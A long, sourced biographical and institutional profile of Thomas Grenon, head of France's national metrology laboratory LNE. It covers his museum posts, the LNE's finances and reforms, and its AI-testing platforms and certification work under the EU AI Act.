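# Thomas Grenon, director general of France's national metrology and testing laboratory (LNE)

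## The LNE and Grenon's career before 2016

Thomas Grenon is a French engineer and manager of public bodies. Since March 2016 he has been director general of the Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE), France's national laboratory for measurement, testing and certification. He still held the post in 2026, when the laboratory turned 125, and LNE's *125 years of expertise* (2026) includes a message from him. Earlier, he worked in three ministries and spent several years in private finance before holding senior posts at three state museum bodies.

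### What the LNE does

Metrology, the science of measurement, covers defining units, keeping reference standards and stating how uncertain a result is. A court can use a breathalyser's reading only if someone has checked the device against a standard everyone accepts. The LNE does that checking under its largest contract, which is with the interior ministry and worth about €2 million a year.

The laboratory began in 1901 as a testing service for industry inside the Conservatoire national des arts et métiers, a Paris engineering school. A law of January 1978 made it an EPIC (*établissement public à caractère industriel et commercial*), a state-owned body that sells services and runs partly like a company, and added consumer safety and product certification to its work. Since 2005 it has also led the French metrology network, ten laboratories that maintain the country's measurement standards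 and compare them with those of other countries. *Inspection du Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE)* (de Mercey and Pillet, 2025), by two inspectors from the economy ministry, gives this history and describes the laboratory's two kinds of income. The state paid it €24 million in 2024 for public-service work, which consists of reference measurements, technical help to ministries and research. Commercial sales of calibration, tests, certificates and training brought in €47 million. The government appoints the director general by decree to run the services and represent the laboratory in law, while a separate president chairs its board of 21.

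### Ministries, finance and the Cité des sciences

A full biography of Grenon appears on the *Governance* page of the Prince Albert II of Monaco Foundation, an environmental charity that he helps to run. He presides over its French committee and sat on its scientific and technical committee from 2011 to 2023. The biography cites no decree or other document for any of his posts. Parliamentary records and the Muséum's own publications confirm the two museum posts he held after 2005, but his training and his posts before that year remain unconfirmed.

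The biography describes Grenon as a "Mines engineer". This can mean a graduate of one of France's *écoles des mines* or a member of the Corps des mines, the body of state engineers that supplies many of the industry ministry's senior officials. The biography does not specify which, and it names no school.

Grenon started in the nuclear department of the industry ministry's energy and raw materials branch, then moved to the finance ministry's department for external economic relations and to the culture ministry. These posts are undated. From 1997 he worked in the private sector, first as deputy chief executive of Financière Agache, a holding company of the Arnault family, who control the luxury group LVMH. He was then corporate secretary of the insurer AXA and an investment manager at the Royal Bank of Scotland.

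In 2003 Grenon returned to public service as director general of the Cité des sciences et de l'industrie, the large science museum at La Villette in Paris, where he stayed two years. The biography doesn't cover his work there or how he and the museum's president divided authority.

### The Réunion des musées nationaux

In 2005, Grenon joined the Réunion des musées nationaux (RMN) as general administrator. The RMN was an EPIC, like the LNE, and did the jobs that France's national museums did not do themselves. Didier Fusillier, president of the RMN's successor, told Kulawick-Assante (2026) in *Meeting with Didier Fusillier, Président of GrandPalaisRmn* that the RMN dates from 1895 and merged with the Grand Palais in 2011. Grenon had left the year before the merger.

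In March 2009, deputies examining the management of the Louvre questioned him at length. According to the transcript, *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Thomas Grenon* (Assemblée nationale, 2009), the RMN spent about €30 million a year on works of art for the national collections and staged about thirty exhibitions. It also published around 150 titles a year, ran forty museum shops and a photographic agency, and handled ticketing. It had about 850 permanent staff and a budget of around €150 million, more than 85% of which it earned itself.

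Grenon's main subject that day was the RMN's finances. Five years earlier it had been losing €4 million to €5 million a year and had accumulated losses of €46 million. Since 2007 it had earned a little over €3 million a year. He put this down to structural changes, the first of them "steering by margin", which means judging an activity by the money left after costs. The LNE has also worked this way for about ten years, according to de Mercey and Pillet. The RMN also cut 191 full-time posts between 2004 and 2008 and reduced its support costs by about a third. It could not make staff redundant on economic grounds, so it left vacancies unfilled and retrained or moved people. It also dismissed a few for misconduct.

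These are his own figures, and nearly all of them start in 2004, the year before he arrived, so some of the recovery may be due to his predecessor. Nicolas Perruchot, one of the deputies leading the inquiry, accepted that the RMN had improved a great deal, but was more interested in why its relations with the Louvre were so poor.

The quarrel was about who should do what. Grenon compared the RMN to the IT department of a large company, where every big subsidiary is sure it would do better alone, yet buying together is cheaper. Small museums needed the RMN's services, but the Louvre, which had won the right to publish its own books, mostly did not. The RMN had bid for seventeen of the Louvre's publishing contracts and won none. Both then sold near-identical visitor guides from the same counters. The RMN had been selling 70,000 copies at €15, but after the Louvre brought out its own guide at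 €12, the RMN had to match the price and sold 35,000. Grenon put the cost to the state at about €500,000. He could not simply break with the Louvre, because its shop brought in about a third of the RMN's commercial sales.

The RMN and the Louvre also disagreed about photographs, because the Louvre had let outside photographers sell images of its works in return for free use of the images. The RMN offered museums half the income from its picture sales, so that both sides would have the same financial interest. On publishing, Grenon wanted the culture ministry either to decide who published or to order the two to publish jointly. Richard Dell'Agnola, another of the deputies leading the inquiry, had some sympathy and thought the RMN had a reputation for high overheads partly because it was the only body that calculated them.

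The RMN had a board president and a general administrator. When Jean-Paul Cluzel, already head of the Grand Palais, became president, his task was to draw up a cultural plan for all the Grand Palais's spaces, according to the Ministère de la Culture's *Jean-Paul Cluzel nommé président de la Réunion des Musées nationaux*. The deputies had asked Grenon about staff numbers, prices, contracts and the Mona Lisa flip-flops in the Louvre shop. This suggests that the general administrator ran the business while the president looked after its cultural direction, though neither document sets out their legal powers.

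### The Muséum national d'histoire naturelle

At the Muséum the division of powers is much better documented, because it became a public problem while Grenon was there. He succeeded Bertrand-Pierre Galey as director general in 2010. (Galey now sits on the Monaco foundation's French committee too.)

The Muséum goes back to a royal garden of medicinal plants founded in 1635. A brochure from the Muséum national d'Histoire naturelle (2016) lists five tasks: to keep the national natural history collections, do research, teach, give expert advice and inform the public. AERES, the agency that then evaluated French universities and research bodies, reported in its *Rapport d'évaluation du Muséum national d'Histoire naturelle* (2013) that the Muséum held nearly 70 million specimens and employed 1,600 people, on sixteen sites with more than 120 buildings, some of them dilapidated. Its budget for 2013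 was €106 million.

A 2001 decree had divided the leadership of the Muséum between a president and a director general. The president, a scientist, chaired the board and could hold no management post. The director general prepared and carried out the budget, managed the staff and was responsible for the care of the collections. In the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Bruno David, président du Muséum national d'histoire naturelle* (2016), David, who became president in 2015, told deputies that his predecessor, Gilles Bœuf, had embodied the Muséum as a scientist but had no power, like a president of France's Fourth Republic. So during Grenon's tenure, the director general was in principle responsible for management decisions at the Muséum.

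AERES thought that this arrangement had improved the Muséum's management but had defined the two roles too vaguely. It also saw a risk that a director general with no obligation to teach or do research would lack standing among scientists. From 2010 the supervising ministries wrote three times to the Muséum's leaders, asking them to rethink its governance, without result. In April 2012 most of the staff-elected board members resigned, mainly because they disagreed with the general management's plans to restructure the institution. The ministries then took charge of the reform themselves.

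It is hard to say how far this counts against Grenon. The evaluators credited the Muséum with putting its accounts in order and reducing the number of its laboratories, but did not separate Galey's eight years from Grenon's first three. They also found that managers had explained some decisions badly and should have listened more to staff representatives. But they too favoured restructuring, and suggested merging scientific departments. David later cut the departments to three. He also reduced the Muséum's main management units from sixteen to seven, which caused some tension as well. The way Grenon made the changes probably caused him at least as much difficulty as the changes themselves.

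#### The Paris zoo

The Monaco foundation's biography credits the Muséum under Grenon with reopening the botany gallery, the mineralogy gallery, the Paris zoo and the Musée de l'Homme, all of which had been closed for years. The zoo, in the Bois de Vincennes, drew criticism.

The Parc zoologique de Paris had opened in 1934 and closed for renovation in November 2008. The Muséum could not fund the work itself, so it turned to a public-private partnership, in which a private group would design, finance, build and maintain the site over 25 years in return for a yearly rent. The procedure began in December 2007, according to the zoo's *Public-private partnerships* page, and ended with the choice of Chrysalis, a consortium that included the builder Bouygues and the state-owned Caisse des Dépôts. The parties signed the contract on 24 February 2010.

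Grenon wrote the foreword to the Muséum national d'Histoire naturelle's *Rénovation du Parc zoologique de Paris* (2013), a press pack issued a year before the zoo reopened. He wanted the zoo to be more than exotic recreation, with visitors entering the animals' own surroundings and a place for conservation and research. The plan was for more than 1,000 animals on 14.5 hectares, in five "biozones" ranging from Patagonia to Madagascar. The pack gives the cost both as an investment of €151 million and as a budget of €157 million for the partnership (€30 million of it from the research ministry), plus €10 million from the Muséum's own funds. It also forecasts 1.8 million visitors.

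Mazetier (2012), a Socialist deputy for Paris, had already attacked the financing in *Question écrite n° 127321*. By her figures, the rent was €12.25 million a year, or more than €306 million over the 25 years. To cover it, the zoo would need at least 1.5 million visitors a year, a level it had never reached, at €15 to €20 a ticket. Even at that attendance, the rent would come to about €8 per visitor. She added that a sixth biozone had no funding and would need another €30 million, and that the Muséum could lose its whole budget if it defaulted and the state refused to step in. Her question lapsed without an answer when the parliamentary term ended that June.

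The zoo reopened in 2014, and she turned out to be right about attendance. In December 2016 David told deputies that the partnership was costing €12 million to €14 million a year and was based on unrealistic visitor forecasts. He had commissioned a comparison with sixty European zoos, and thought the forecast absurd for a site with so few animals and so little covered space. The zoo had 16,000 visitors on its best day that spring, but 500 on a rainy day. He also blamed a wet season and the fall in visits after the terrorist attacks. The Muséum had drawn on its reserves two years running to absorb the losses and could not do so a third time.

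The state auditor, the Cour des comptes (2018), agreed, calling the Muséum's finances alarming and finding that the zoo's income did not cover the cost of the contract. The higher education ministry admitted the same about attendance in a written answer published by the Assemblée nationale.

Grenon had a smaller part in this than the dates suggest. The Muséum chose the partnership and ran most of the tender under Galey. The contract dates from February 2010, and the biography gives only the year of Grenon's arrival, so he may not have been in office when the Muséum signed. He did oversee the construction and the opening, and the forecast of 1.8 million visitors appeared in a document with his foreword, sixteen months after Mazetier had questioned a lower forecast.

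#### The other reopenings and his departure

The two galleries, both in the Jardin des Plantes, attracted less attention. According to the 2013 press pack, the national herbarium would be inaugurated that September and a "treasures" exhibition would open in the mineralogy gallery in December, but the actual openings may have come later. By July 2015 only the Musée de l'Homme, the Muséum's museum of humankind, was still under renovation.

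That month the Muséum national d'Histoire naturelle (2015) announced that David would take over as president on 1 September, which completed the reform of its statutes. His office combined the old presidency with Grenon's post of director general, which no longer existed separately. The Musée de l'Homme was due to reopen on 17 October, more than six weeks after David took charge. Grenon can claim credit for much of the renovation, but the biography's claim that the museum reopened under his leadership is an exaggeration. The biography gives no date for his departure from the Muséum, and the next post it lists is the LNE, in March 2016.

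## Running the LNE since 2016: appointment, reforms and finances

The government appointed Grenon by a decree of 7 March 2016, and he took over on 1 April. Both dates appear in the Ministère de l'Économie, des Finances et de la Relance's *Décision du 30 juin 2021* (2021), in which two ministers set his annual pay from May 2021 at €125,000 in basic salary, a personal supplement of €21,000 and up to €31,250 for meeting objectives.

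He has spent about twice as long at the LNE as at either the RMN or the Muséum. The LNE's *Rapport d'activité 2025* lists him as director general as of 1 March 2026, and the government does not appear to have named a successor since.

### The director general's powers

Grenon runs the LNE with an executive committee of its main directors. The board that oversees him meets at least three times a year and has seven members from the state, seven from the staff and seven outsiders chosen for their expertise or to represent consumers. Its president since 2020, Grégoire Olivier, is also an executive at the carmaker Stellantis, so responsibility for management falls on Grenon much more clearly than it did at the Muséum.

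The decree that governs the LNE sets no limit on Grenon's term as director general. An inspection in 2019 recommended setting a limit and adding more business people to the board. In their follow-up, de Mercey and Pillet found that the term was still open-ended. They did not repeat the recommendation to limit it, but did repeat that the ethics committee, which advises the director general, should answer to the board. Some people who attend the board wanted to know more about that committee's work. The members interviewed were otherwise very satisfied with the information they received, including Grenon's regular updates.

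Much of the outside evidence on Grenon's management comes from this second inspection, by the Conseil général de l'économie (CGE), the economy ministry's inspection and advisory body. The CGE put the LNE on its programme for 2024. Between December 2024 and April 2025, its two inspectors met the executive committee, staff at several levels, board members, ministry officials and a few outside partners, and visited the Paris and Trappes sites. They sent Grenon a draft on 9 July 2025 and adjusted some wording after comments from the LNE and the ministry. He raised no substantive objections. Many of the inspectors' figures came from the LNE itself.

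### From loss to profit

According to his biography on the Prince Albert II of Monaco Foundation's site, Grenon's reforms turned the LNE's finances around and produced "historic annual results from 2017". The accounts support the claim of a turnaround better than the claim of historic results.

The figures below for 2014 to 2017 come from LNE (2018), and the 2018 result comes from the trade magazine Contrôles Essais Mesures. The 2019 figure, from the LNE's *Rapport d'activité 2019*, is the profit before staff received their share. The figures for 2020 to 2024 come from De Mercey and Pillet, and the 2025 figures come from the LNE's latest annual report.

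| Year | Net result (€m) | Commercial turnover (€m) |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | −0.8 | 53.4 |
| 2015 | −3.3 | 54.0 |
| 2016 | 0.3 | 54.7 |
| 2017 | 2.6 | 55.2 |
| 2018 | 2.1 | – |
| 2019 | 6.7 (before profit-sharing) | – |
| 2020 | 1.7 | 39.0 |
| 2021 | 3.1 | 42.9 |
| 2022 | 1.4 | 41.3 |
| 2023 | 1.2 | 44.1 |
| 2024 | 6.7 | 47.0 |
| 2025 | 3.6 | 47.5 |

The 2019 and 2024 results aren't comparable, although they look identical. In 2018 the profit was close to €4.5 million before profit-sharing and €2.1 million after it, so the true net result for 2019 was probably nearer €4 million.

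The LNE recovered quickly, from an operating loss of €3.9 million in 2015 to an operating profit of €5.2 million in 2017, both before profit-sharing. Sales rose by only €1.2 million in those two years and the state's metrology subsidy barely changed, so most of the €9.1 million improvement must have come from lower costs or from giving up work that lost money. For example, Grenon said in an interview for LNE's *Rapport d'activité 2018* that the laboratory had stopped making products for sale, which brought in revenue but lost money.

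It is less certain how much of this was his doing. The LNE credited him with starting the reforms, and Contrôles Essais Mesures attributed the new strategy to his arrival. But more than two-thirds of the improvement came in 2016, when he was in charge for nine months and the budget had presumably already been set. The LNE also seems to have adopted steering by margin around 2015, possibly before he arrived. He already knew the method from the RMN, so he probably at least extended it. On balance, he deserves a large share of the credit for 2017 and somewhat less for 2016.

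The LNE has made a profit every year since Grenon arrived, including during the pandemic and the energy crisis, but calling its results "historic" is an exaggeration. Contrôles Essais Mesures went further and reported record results every year, although net profit fell between 2017 and 2018, and the profits of 2020, 2022 and 2023 were also below that of 2017. The auditors certified the group's 2022 accounts without reservation in their *Rapport des commissaires aux comptes sur les comptes consolidés*.

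### GMED, BYCYB and the move to new fields

The LNE's turnover fell sharply between 2017 and 2020, mostly because it moved its certification of medical devices into GMED, a wholly owned subsidiary whose sales are not counted in the laboratory's own. The pandemic also contributed.

This is the easiest of Grenon's reforms to trace in the accounts. In 2025, GMED's French company had sales of €30.6 million and a net profit of €1 million, and its American subsidiary had sales of $16 million. The two companies and a new office in Hong Kong employed nearly 300 people, and 76% of GMED's new clients were outside France. GMED paid the LNE €2 million in royalties and €250,000 in dividends that year, together equal to more than 60% of the laboratory's net profit.

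However, demand for GMED's certificates depends heavily on European law, which requires an approved body to check many medical devices before sale. When the EU extended the transition to its new rules and began simplifying them, some manufacturers put off certification for several years, and sales at the French company fell from €31.6 million to €30.6 million.

The LNE did something similar in cybersecurity in 2025, when it set up BYCYB with CRYPT.ON IT, a cryptography specialist. Each partner owns half. BYCYB certifies information systems and products, tests them for weaknesses and trains staff. It took over the LNE's certification work on 1 August, once it had its own accreditations. By the end of the year it had 25 employees and had made €1.1 million in sales, which is too little to judge it by. In March 2025 the LNE also placed its subsidiaries under a single holding company, partly for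 tax reasons.

The biography also credits Grenon with moving the laboratory into high-value fields such as nanotechnology, cybersecurity, health and artificial intelligence. The LNE certainly gave up some older work. It stopped testing toys and childcare products for the authorities that police the market, because the tests had begun to lose money and the authorities rarely asked for them. (A joint venture in Hong Kong still offers toy testing to manufacturers and importers.)

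So far the new fields have brought in research funding more than customers. Research and study contracts earned €6.8 million in 2024 and a record €7.4 million in 2025. The inspectors attributed the strong rise in 2024 to the national quantum plan. Commercial growth in 2025 came from metrology, a much older activity, where sales rose by 10% to €20.9 million because of demand from the nuclear, defence and aerospace industries. Testing sales fell by 10%.

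### How commercial profit pays for public service

The LNE used to look at each business unit's turnover. It now manages each unit by its margin, counting a share of overheads among the unit's costs. Commercial work must never make a loss, and public-service work should break even. Bonuses for operational directors, unit heads and sales staff depend on the margin. The LNE keeps separate accounts for the two kinds of work, which lets it check that the state's subsidy pays only for public service.

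In practice, the LNE's public-service work runs at a loss, and commercial profit makes up the difference. In 2024 this work cost €30.1 million, of which the state and research contracts covered €28.8 million. Commercial work made a surplus of €7.9 million. About €1.2 million of this went to public service, and the remaining €6.7 million was the LNE's net profit.

Energy prices contributed a good deal to that record year. The public-service laboratories use a lot of electricity, and in 2023 the LNE had paid about €4 million more than usual for energy, which helped push the public-service deficit to €2.9 million. Management responded by raising prices by 8% on average. Commercial sales rose by 7%, so practically all the growth came from the price rise. In 2024 management raised prices by another 4.5%, sales grew by 6% and energy became cheaper.

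Management chose to raise prices, and the decision was sound, since few customers left. Grenon had no control over energy prices, which hurt the LNE's results in 2023 and helped them in 2024. De Mercey and Pillet thought the 2024 results were excellent but noted that exceptional factors had contributed to them.

In 2025 the commercial surplus fell to €6.5 million and the public-service deficit rose again to €2.9 million, leaving an overall surplus of €3.6 million. The state had cut its subsidy by 7.2%, or roughly €1.7 million, about as much as the deficit grew. The accounts value the business transferred to BYCYB at €1.7 million, and if the LNE booked this as a gain, the ordinary commercial surplus was under €5 million. In his foreword to the annual report, Grenon wrote that commercial turnover grew by 3%, but the accounts show little more than 1%. He may have been adjusting for the business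 transferred to BYCYB.

### The subsidy and the performance contracts

From 2014 to 2024 the state paid between €23 million and €24 million a year for metrology at the LNE and in the network it leads. Inflation reduced the real value of this funding by nearly 20%, mostly after 2021. For 2025 the ministry cut the payment to €22.3 million, as part of a reduction for all organisations funded from the same budget programme. The LNE heard of the cut early in the year but received formal notice only at the end of June.

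France already spent little on scientific metrology. According to figures the LNE gave the inspectors, its budget was €8.50 per €1 million of GDP, compared with €25.10 in Italy, €28.90 in the United Kingdom and €41.80 in Germany. Of the eight countries compared, only China spent less. The inspectors warned that these figures are only orders of magnitude because countries organise metrology differently. In 2020 the heads of the LNE and its main partners had written to the economy minister to ask for new investment. De Mercey and Pillet called the low priority given to metrology regrettable and recommended that the subsidy at least keep pace with inflation.

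The state sets out what it expects for this money in a performance contract. The 2017 to 2020 contract required the LNE to continue its recovery. The next, for 2021 to 2024, had 15 objectives and 20 indicators. The laboratory met every target in 2021, 18 in both 2022 and 2023, and 17 in 2024.

The LNE's main failure was in its work on technical standards. Its experts sit on the committees that write them, partly on behalf of the public authorities, and the contract called for 11,000 hours of this work a year. They did 10,860 hours in 2022, 8,692 in 2023 and 7,585 in 2024. The LNE blamed energy costs and inadequate public-service budgets.

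This explanation is convincing for 2023 but less so for 2024. Support for standards and regulation cost the LNE about €1 million that year. At the same rate, the missing 3,400 hours would have cost about €450,000, when the LNE's net profit was €6.7 million. Management had to set the budget before it knew the year's results, and the rule that public service should balance leaves little room to spend more. Still, the shortfall was partly a choice. The LNE withdrew from committees on toy safety, tobacco and fire resistance, and kept its seats on those for metrology, quantum technologies and other fields it considers strategic. The ministry accepted that priorities could change but thought the LNE should have consulted it first.

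The contract for 2025 to 2029, signed on 13 June 2025, lowers the target to 7,000 hours. It also asks for 15 doctoral theses a year, when the LNE had between 19 and 24 under the previous contract. Both targets are below what the laboratory was already achieving, so it can meet them without improving.

European metrology research is one area where the LNE's public-service work has not shrunk. France pays 13.2% of the participating states' share of the current European metrology programme, up from 8.5% in the previous one, making it the second-largest contributor. This commitment by the state allows the LNE to join many more projects. The LNE's research director has chaired the programme's committee since 2022. The LNE now prefers research for which someone else pays at least half the cost, which favours subjects supported by a government or European programme. It has suspended some work it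 considered less urgent, such as in nanomedicine.

### Pay and the staff votes

Recruiting and keeping specialists is the LNE's main management problem, according to de Mercey and Pillet. Nearly all its staff come from outside the civil service, yet the state limits how fast their average pay can rise, as it does for other public bodies. The LNE has asked several times for an exemption on the grounds that it earns most of its own income. An agreement seemed close in 2024 but was not reached.

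Management could still change how it distributed the money. Staff widely regarded the bonus system as outdated because it evened out increases and worked much like promotion by seniority. In 2022 they narrowly voted down an agreement for a new pay scale.

According to the biography, Grenon introduced "an innovative company agreement validated by referendum". The biography gives neither the date nor the terms, and the agreement remains unconfirmed. If it existed, it was separate from the one that staff voted down in 2022.

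Grenon's management tried again in 2025 and signed an agreement with staff representatives in November. The new system took effect in January 2026 and links pay more closely to individual performance. It responds to a June 2025 staff survey, in which more than 90% were satisfied with their autonomy and the trust placed in them, but many wanted their pay to better reflect performance and responsibility. Profit-sharing has helped in the meantime, reaching its maximum of 6% of the wage bill in both 2024 and 2025, up from 3.3% in 2023.

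### Excellence 2030

The new pay system is also part of Excellence 2030, the strategy the board adopted unanimously in December 2024. Unlike the performance contract, which covers the LNE's duties to the state, Excellence 2030 covers the whole organisation, including its commercial work. About a hundred employees in nine working groups helped to draft it. Grenon's team launched it in March 2025 at the Cité des sciences, which he had once run.

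Most of LNE's *Excellence 2030* continues the previous plan, LNE 2025. The four priorities are still industry, digital technology, health and safety, and the environment. Nine internal projects are meant to connect research more closely with services, cut delays for customers, control costs and improve working life. *Excellence 2030* acknowledges that the earlier plan left the laboratory still needing to build a culture in which departments work together, and that turning research into services requires better communication between teams.

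The plan's financial forecasts are cautious. Revenue is to grow by a little over 3% a year and running costs by 2%, with investment averaging €10.6 million. The workforce is to grow by no more than 5% by the end of 2030. Gross operating profit is forecast to fall back from 19% of commercial turnover in 2024 to an average of about 8%. The plan also assumes that the state's operating subsidy will rise by 2% a year, which the inspectors described as really a wish, but the subsidy fell in the plan's first year.

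## How AI testing became part of the LNE's work

The LNE was testing AI systems eight years before Grenon arrived. Guillaume Avrin, then head of its AI evaluation department, told the trade magazine ActuIA in 2021 that the work began in 2008, when the public authorities asked for it for reasons of national sovereignty. In 2015 the laboratory started developing Matics, free software for scoring systems that translate text, transcribe speech or recognise speakers.

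Avrin counted more than 950 evaluations since 2008, in language, images and robotics, but did not break the total down by year, so it is hard to say how large this activity was by 2016. The figure doesn't help measure later growth either, because the LNE's *Certification de processus pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a sales leaflet from March 2024, still gives it as more than 950.

According to Avrin, AI became a top priority for the LNE only around 2018, two years into Grenon's tenure, because it had become one for the country. France launched its national AI strategy that year. In March, Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, proposed in a report on AI policy that the LNE become the competent authority for evaluating AI systems. The state later divided this work among several bodies in a network called INESIA. AI testing was already an established specialism at the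 LNE when Grenon arrived, and much of the pressure to expand it came from outside the laboratory.

### What testing an AI system involves

In a typical evaluation, the LNE decides what to measure, writes the test protocol, assembles the test data and scores the results. An example from 2018 is the ROSE challenge, in which four research teams built robots to pull weeds growing between crop plants. The LNE and Irstea, a public research institute for agriculture and the environment, prepared experimental plots and field data for the challenge. After a trial run, the robots were to compete in the field from June 2019 to July 2021. The LNE would score how well each one perceived the plants, decided what to do and weeded on its own. An official at the national research agency, which funded the challenge, said the agency trusted the LNE partly because the laboratory had no commercial interest in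 the technologies it was judging.

AI is harder to test than most of what the LNE measures. A laboratory can check an ordinary machine against a fixed specification. An AI system has to cope with situations that nobody specified in advance, so the tester must choose which conditions to vary, such as light or weather, and how finely. With deep learning, the tester usually can't interpret the system's internal rules either, and so has to feed it inputs and compare its outputs with known correct answers. The reliability of the result depends on the quality of the test data, which must resemble real use and exclude anything the system learned from.

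Avrin used driving to illustrate the problem. A person can pass a driving test in thirty minutes, but a self-driving vehicle must cover thousands of kilometres before approval. Its tests need to include accidents or near-accidents, which testers can only create in simulation. But a simulation always simplifies reality, so testers have to trade coverage against realism. Avrin presented LE.IA, the LNE's laboratory for evaluating AI, as a response to this problem.

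### From a national network to three platforms

The LNE conceived LE.IA in 2018. De Mercey and Pillet quote the 2019 inspection as advising the LNE to build up its AI expertise in line with Villani's report, if possible with the computer science institute Inria. The inspection also advised the LNE to develop research and commercial work at the same time.

The LNE announced state funding for LE.IA in February 2021. Avrin's department had about fifteen engineers and PhDs at the time, and he expected it to double eventually. He described LE.IA as a network that would bring together France's research laboratories, test centres, data owners and standards bodies. The LNE has since built something smaller, with two test platforms of its own and a third planned.

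The platforms differ in how much of the tested system is real. The system might be a two-legged robot that has to cross a factory and turn a valve.

LE.IA Simulation, which opened in 2023, tests only the robot's algorithm, which receives data from a virtual factory and decides where to move. The LNE can run several million variations of the scene and repeat any of them exactly, which makes it practical to search for rare layouts in which the algorithm chooses a bad route. However, the test leaves out the robot's control loop (the constant correction of its movements) and its computer's processing time, so an algorithm that decides well but too slowly for the real machine could still pass.

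The LNE used a similar method in ULTIMATE, a European project led by the defence and electronics group Thales that finished in 2025. According to the LNE's *Rapport recherche 2025*, its researchers used videos to make a digital copy of a real workplace. They could then change the lighting, or a human operator's appearance and gestures, to test how safely and productively a robot worked beside a person. In a second case, a robot had to identify and sort objects on its own.

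LE.IA Immersion tests the actual robot. Grenon gave the speech at the platform's opening in Trappes, west of Paris, on 14 May 2024. The robot stands inside a 360-degree video projection of the virtual factory and reacts to it using its own computer and battery. Testers can measure its reaction time, its mobility and how its decisions turn into movement. They can still change the scene without building anything, and the manufacturer has to give up the robot only briefly. But the test cannot show how the robot handles physical contact, because a projected valve offers no resistance and a projected step can't trip it. The robot may also react differently to a projected image than to a real object.

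LE.IA Action would be used for physical tests. The plans include rough ground and mazes for walking, handles and valves for manipulation, a climate chamber for tests at different temperatures and cameras to track movement. Some of this equipment may resemble that of NIST, the American standards institute. The LNE could check whether the robot keeps its balance and turns the valve. Physical trials are slow, though, so they could cover only a tiny share of the situations tried in simulation, and a controlled hall is still more orderly than a working factory. De Mercey and Pillet wrote only that the launch was envisaged "in the coming years".

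Until then, LE.IA can't take a robot through all three stages. The LNE does have experience of physical trials from Metrics, a European project described in its *Rapport d'activité 2024*. The project, which the LNE led until 2024, tested about fifty intelligent robots through competitions in the field and on images. The LNE drew on it to develop a general evaluation method that it can apply to different kinds of robots.

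The cost of Immersion is less clear than it should be. De Mercey and Pillet put its funding at €1.5 million, but the contributions they list come to about €1.67 million:

| Source of funds | Contribution (€) |
|---|---|
| EU test facilities programme | 750,000 |
| France Relance, paid by the public bank Bpifrance | 390,000 |
| France Relance, paid by the LNE | 347,000 |
| Saint-Quentin-en-Yvelines, the local authority | 100,000 |
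| PRISSMA, a project on the safety of self-driving vehicles | 82,000 |
| **Total** | **1,669,000** |

They do not explain the difference of roughly €170,000, which is too large to come from rounding. By either total, the LNE paid less than a quarter of the cost. Most of the money came from public programmes, so the platform was a fairly small financial risk for the laboratory.

### A voluntary certificate

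While planning LE.IA, the LNE also began to certify companies that develop AI. In spring 2021 it published a draft standard, open for comment until 21 May, and ActuIA reported that a first official version would follow at the end of June. A working group that included Michelin, Orange and Thales helped write the draft. The group chose to specify the results a company must achieve but not the methods, so as not to slow innovation.

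The certificate covers a company's methods, from the design and development of machine-learning functions to their evaluation and maintenance after release. Auditors first review the company's documents and then visit. If the LNE grants the certificate, the auditors return after 12 and 24 months, and the company must renew after three years. A certificate is therefore evidence that a developer works carefully, but it does not mean that the LNE has tested a particular product. Product testing is done at LE.IA.

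ActuIA reported that the first certificate went to Axionable, a French start-up. Axionable had also been in the working group that wrote the standard, so its certificate is weak evidence of demand from outside the group, though this doesn't mean the audit was lenient. It is unclear how many companies have been certified since. Axionable's Gwendal Bihan expected binding European rules within two or three years and saw the audit as a way to prepare for them.

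The LNE has since added certification to ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, according to its *ISO 42001 certification* page. It still sells its own certificate, including through agrifoodTEF, one of the EU's test facilities. agrifoodTEF's *Certification of AI processes by LNE* describes the certificate as a way to prepare for the AI Act, especially its transparency obligations.

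### The EU test facilities and Inria

The EU set up its Testing and Experimentation Facilities to give companies subsidised access to AI tests in realistic conditions. They are meant especially for start-ups and small firms that can't afford their own test equipment. Each facility is a network of sites across Europe with a single entry point for customers. The LNE takes part in three, covering health, smart cities and agri-food, and has led the French partners in all three since 2023.

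The partners contribute what the LNE lacks. The health partners include the university hospitals of Grenoble, Lyon and Rennes, and the agriculture partners include Inrae, the national agricultural research institute. In the smart cities facility, the French group concentrates on self-driving vehicles, and the partners include the vehicle-testing company UTAC. In relying on partners this way, the facilities come closer than LE.IA's own platforms to the network Avrin described in 2021.

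During 2024 the partners agreed on a catalogue for each facility, wrote quality procedures and matched every service to requirements in the AI Act. A company can get help with the regulations, an analysis of its data or a full test. The LNE considered the facilities fully operational by the end of 2024, but it is unclear how many companies have used them.

The 2019 inspection had suggested a partnership with Inria, and the agreement dates from May 2024. The two institutes agreed to guide research on assessing AI risks, including methods for general-purpose models, and to run regular evaluation campaigns. They also agreed to develop new tests, giving priority to uses covered by the AI Act. Their first joint project, NoLeFa, runs from 2024 to 2026 with European Commission funding and six partners under Inria's lead. It is preparing test facilities for market surveillance authorities, the public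 bodies that check products already on sale. The LNE's task is to develop the evaluation tools and choose case studies to validate them.

### The LNE's place under the AI Act

The AI Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to safety and fundamental rights. It bans those with unacceptable risk, puts the heaviest obligations on high-risk systems and sets separate transparency rules for general-purpose models. In early 2025 the LNE expected the Act to take effect in stages. The bans applied from February 2025, and the rules for general-purpose models were to follow in August 2025. Most other obligations were due in August 2026, and those for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, in August 2027. The technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were still unfinished at the time.

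The LNE's confirmed roles under the Act are technical. It sits on the European committee drafting the standards, and in NoLeFa it is developing tools for the authorities that will enforce the Act. In April 2025 it also joined a group of evaluators at the European AI Office, the Commission department that oversees general-purpose models, to help harmonise test methods.

The role of "notified body" would matter more commercially. EU product laws often require manufacturers to have certain products assessed by one of these organisations, which member states authorise for the purpose. GMED's work on medical devices shows how valuable the role can be. The LNE became a notified body for the cybersecurity rules on radio equipment in November 2024, but it is unconfirmed whether it has the same status under the AI Act.

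### More research than customers

AI research brought the LNE €1.153 million in 2024, through 19 contracts. This was €120,000, or about 12%, more than in 2023. De Mercey and Pillet described the research as dynamic, and it accounted for about a sixth of the laboratory's research and study contracts. But the LNE reported that its research contracts overall grew by 15% that year, so AI was not growing faster than the rest of its research.

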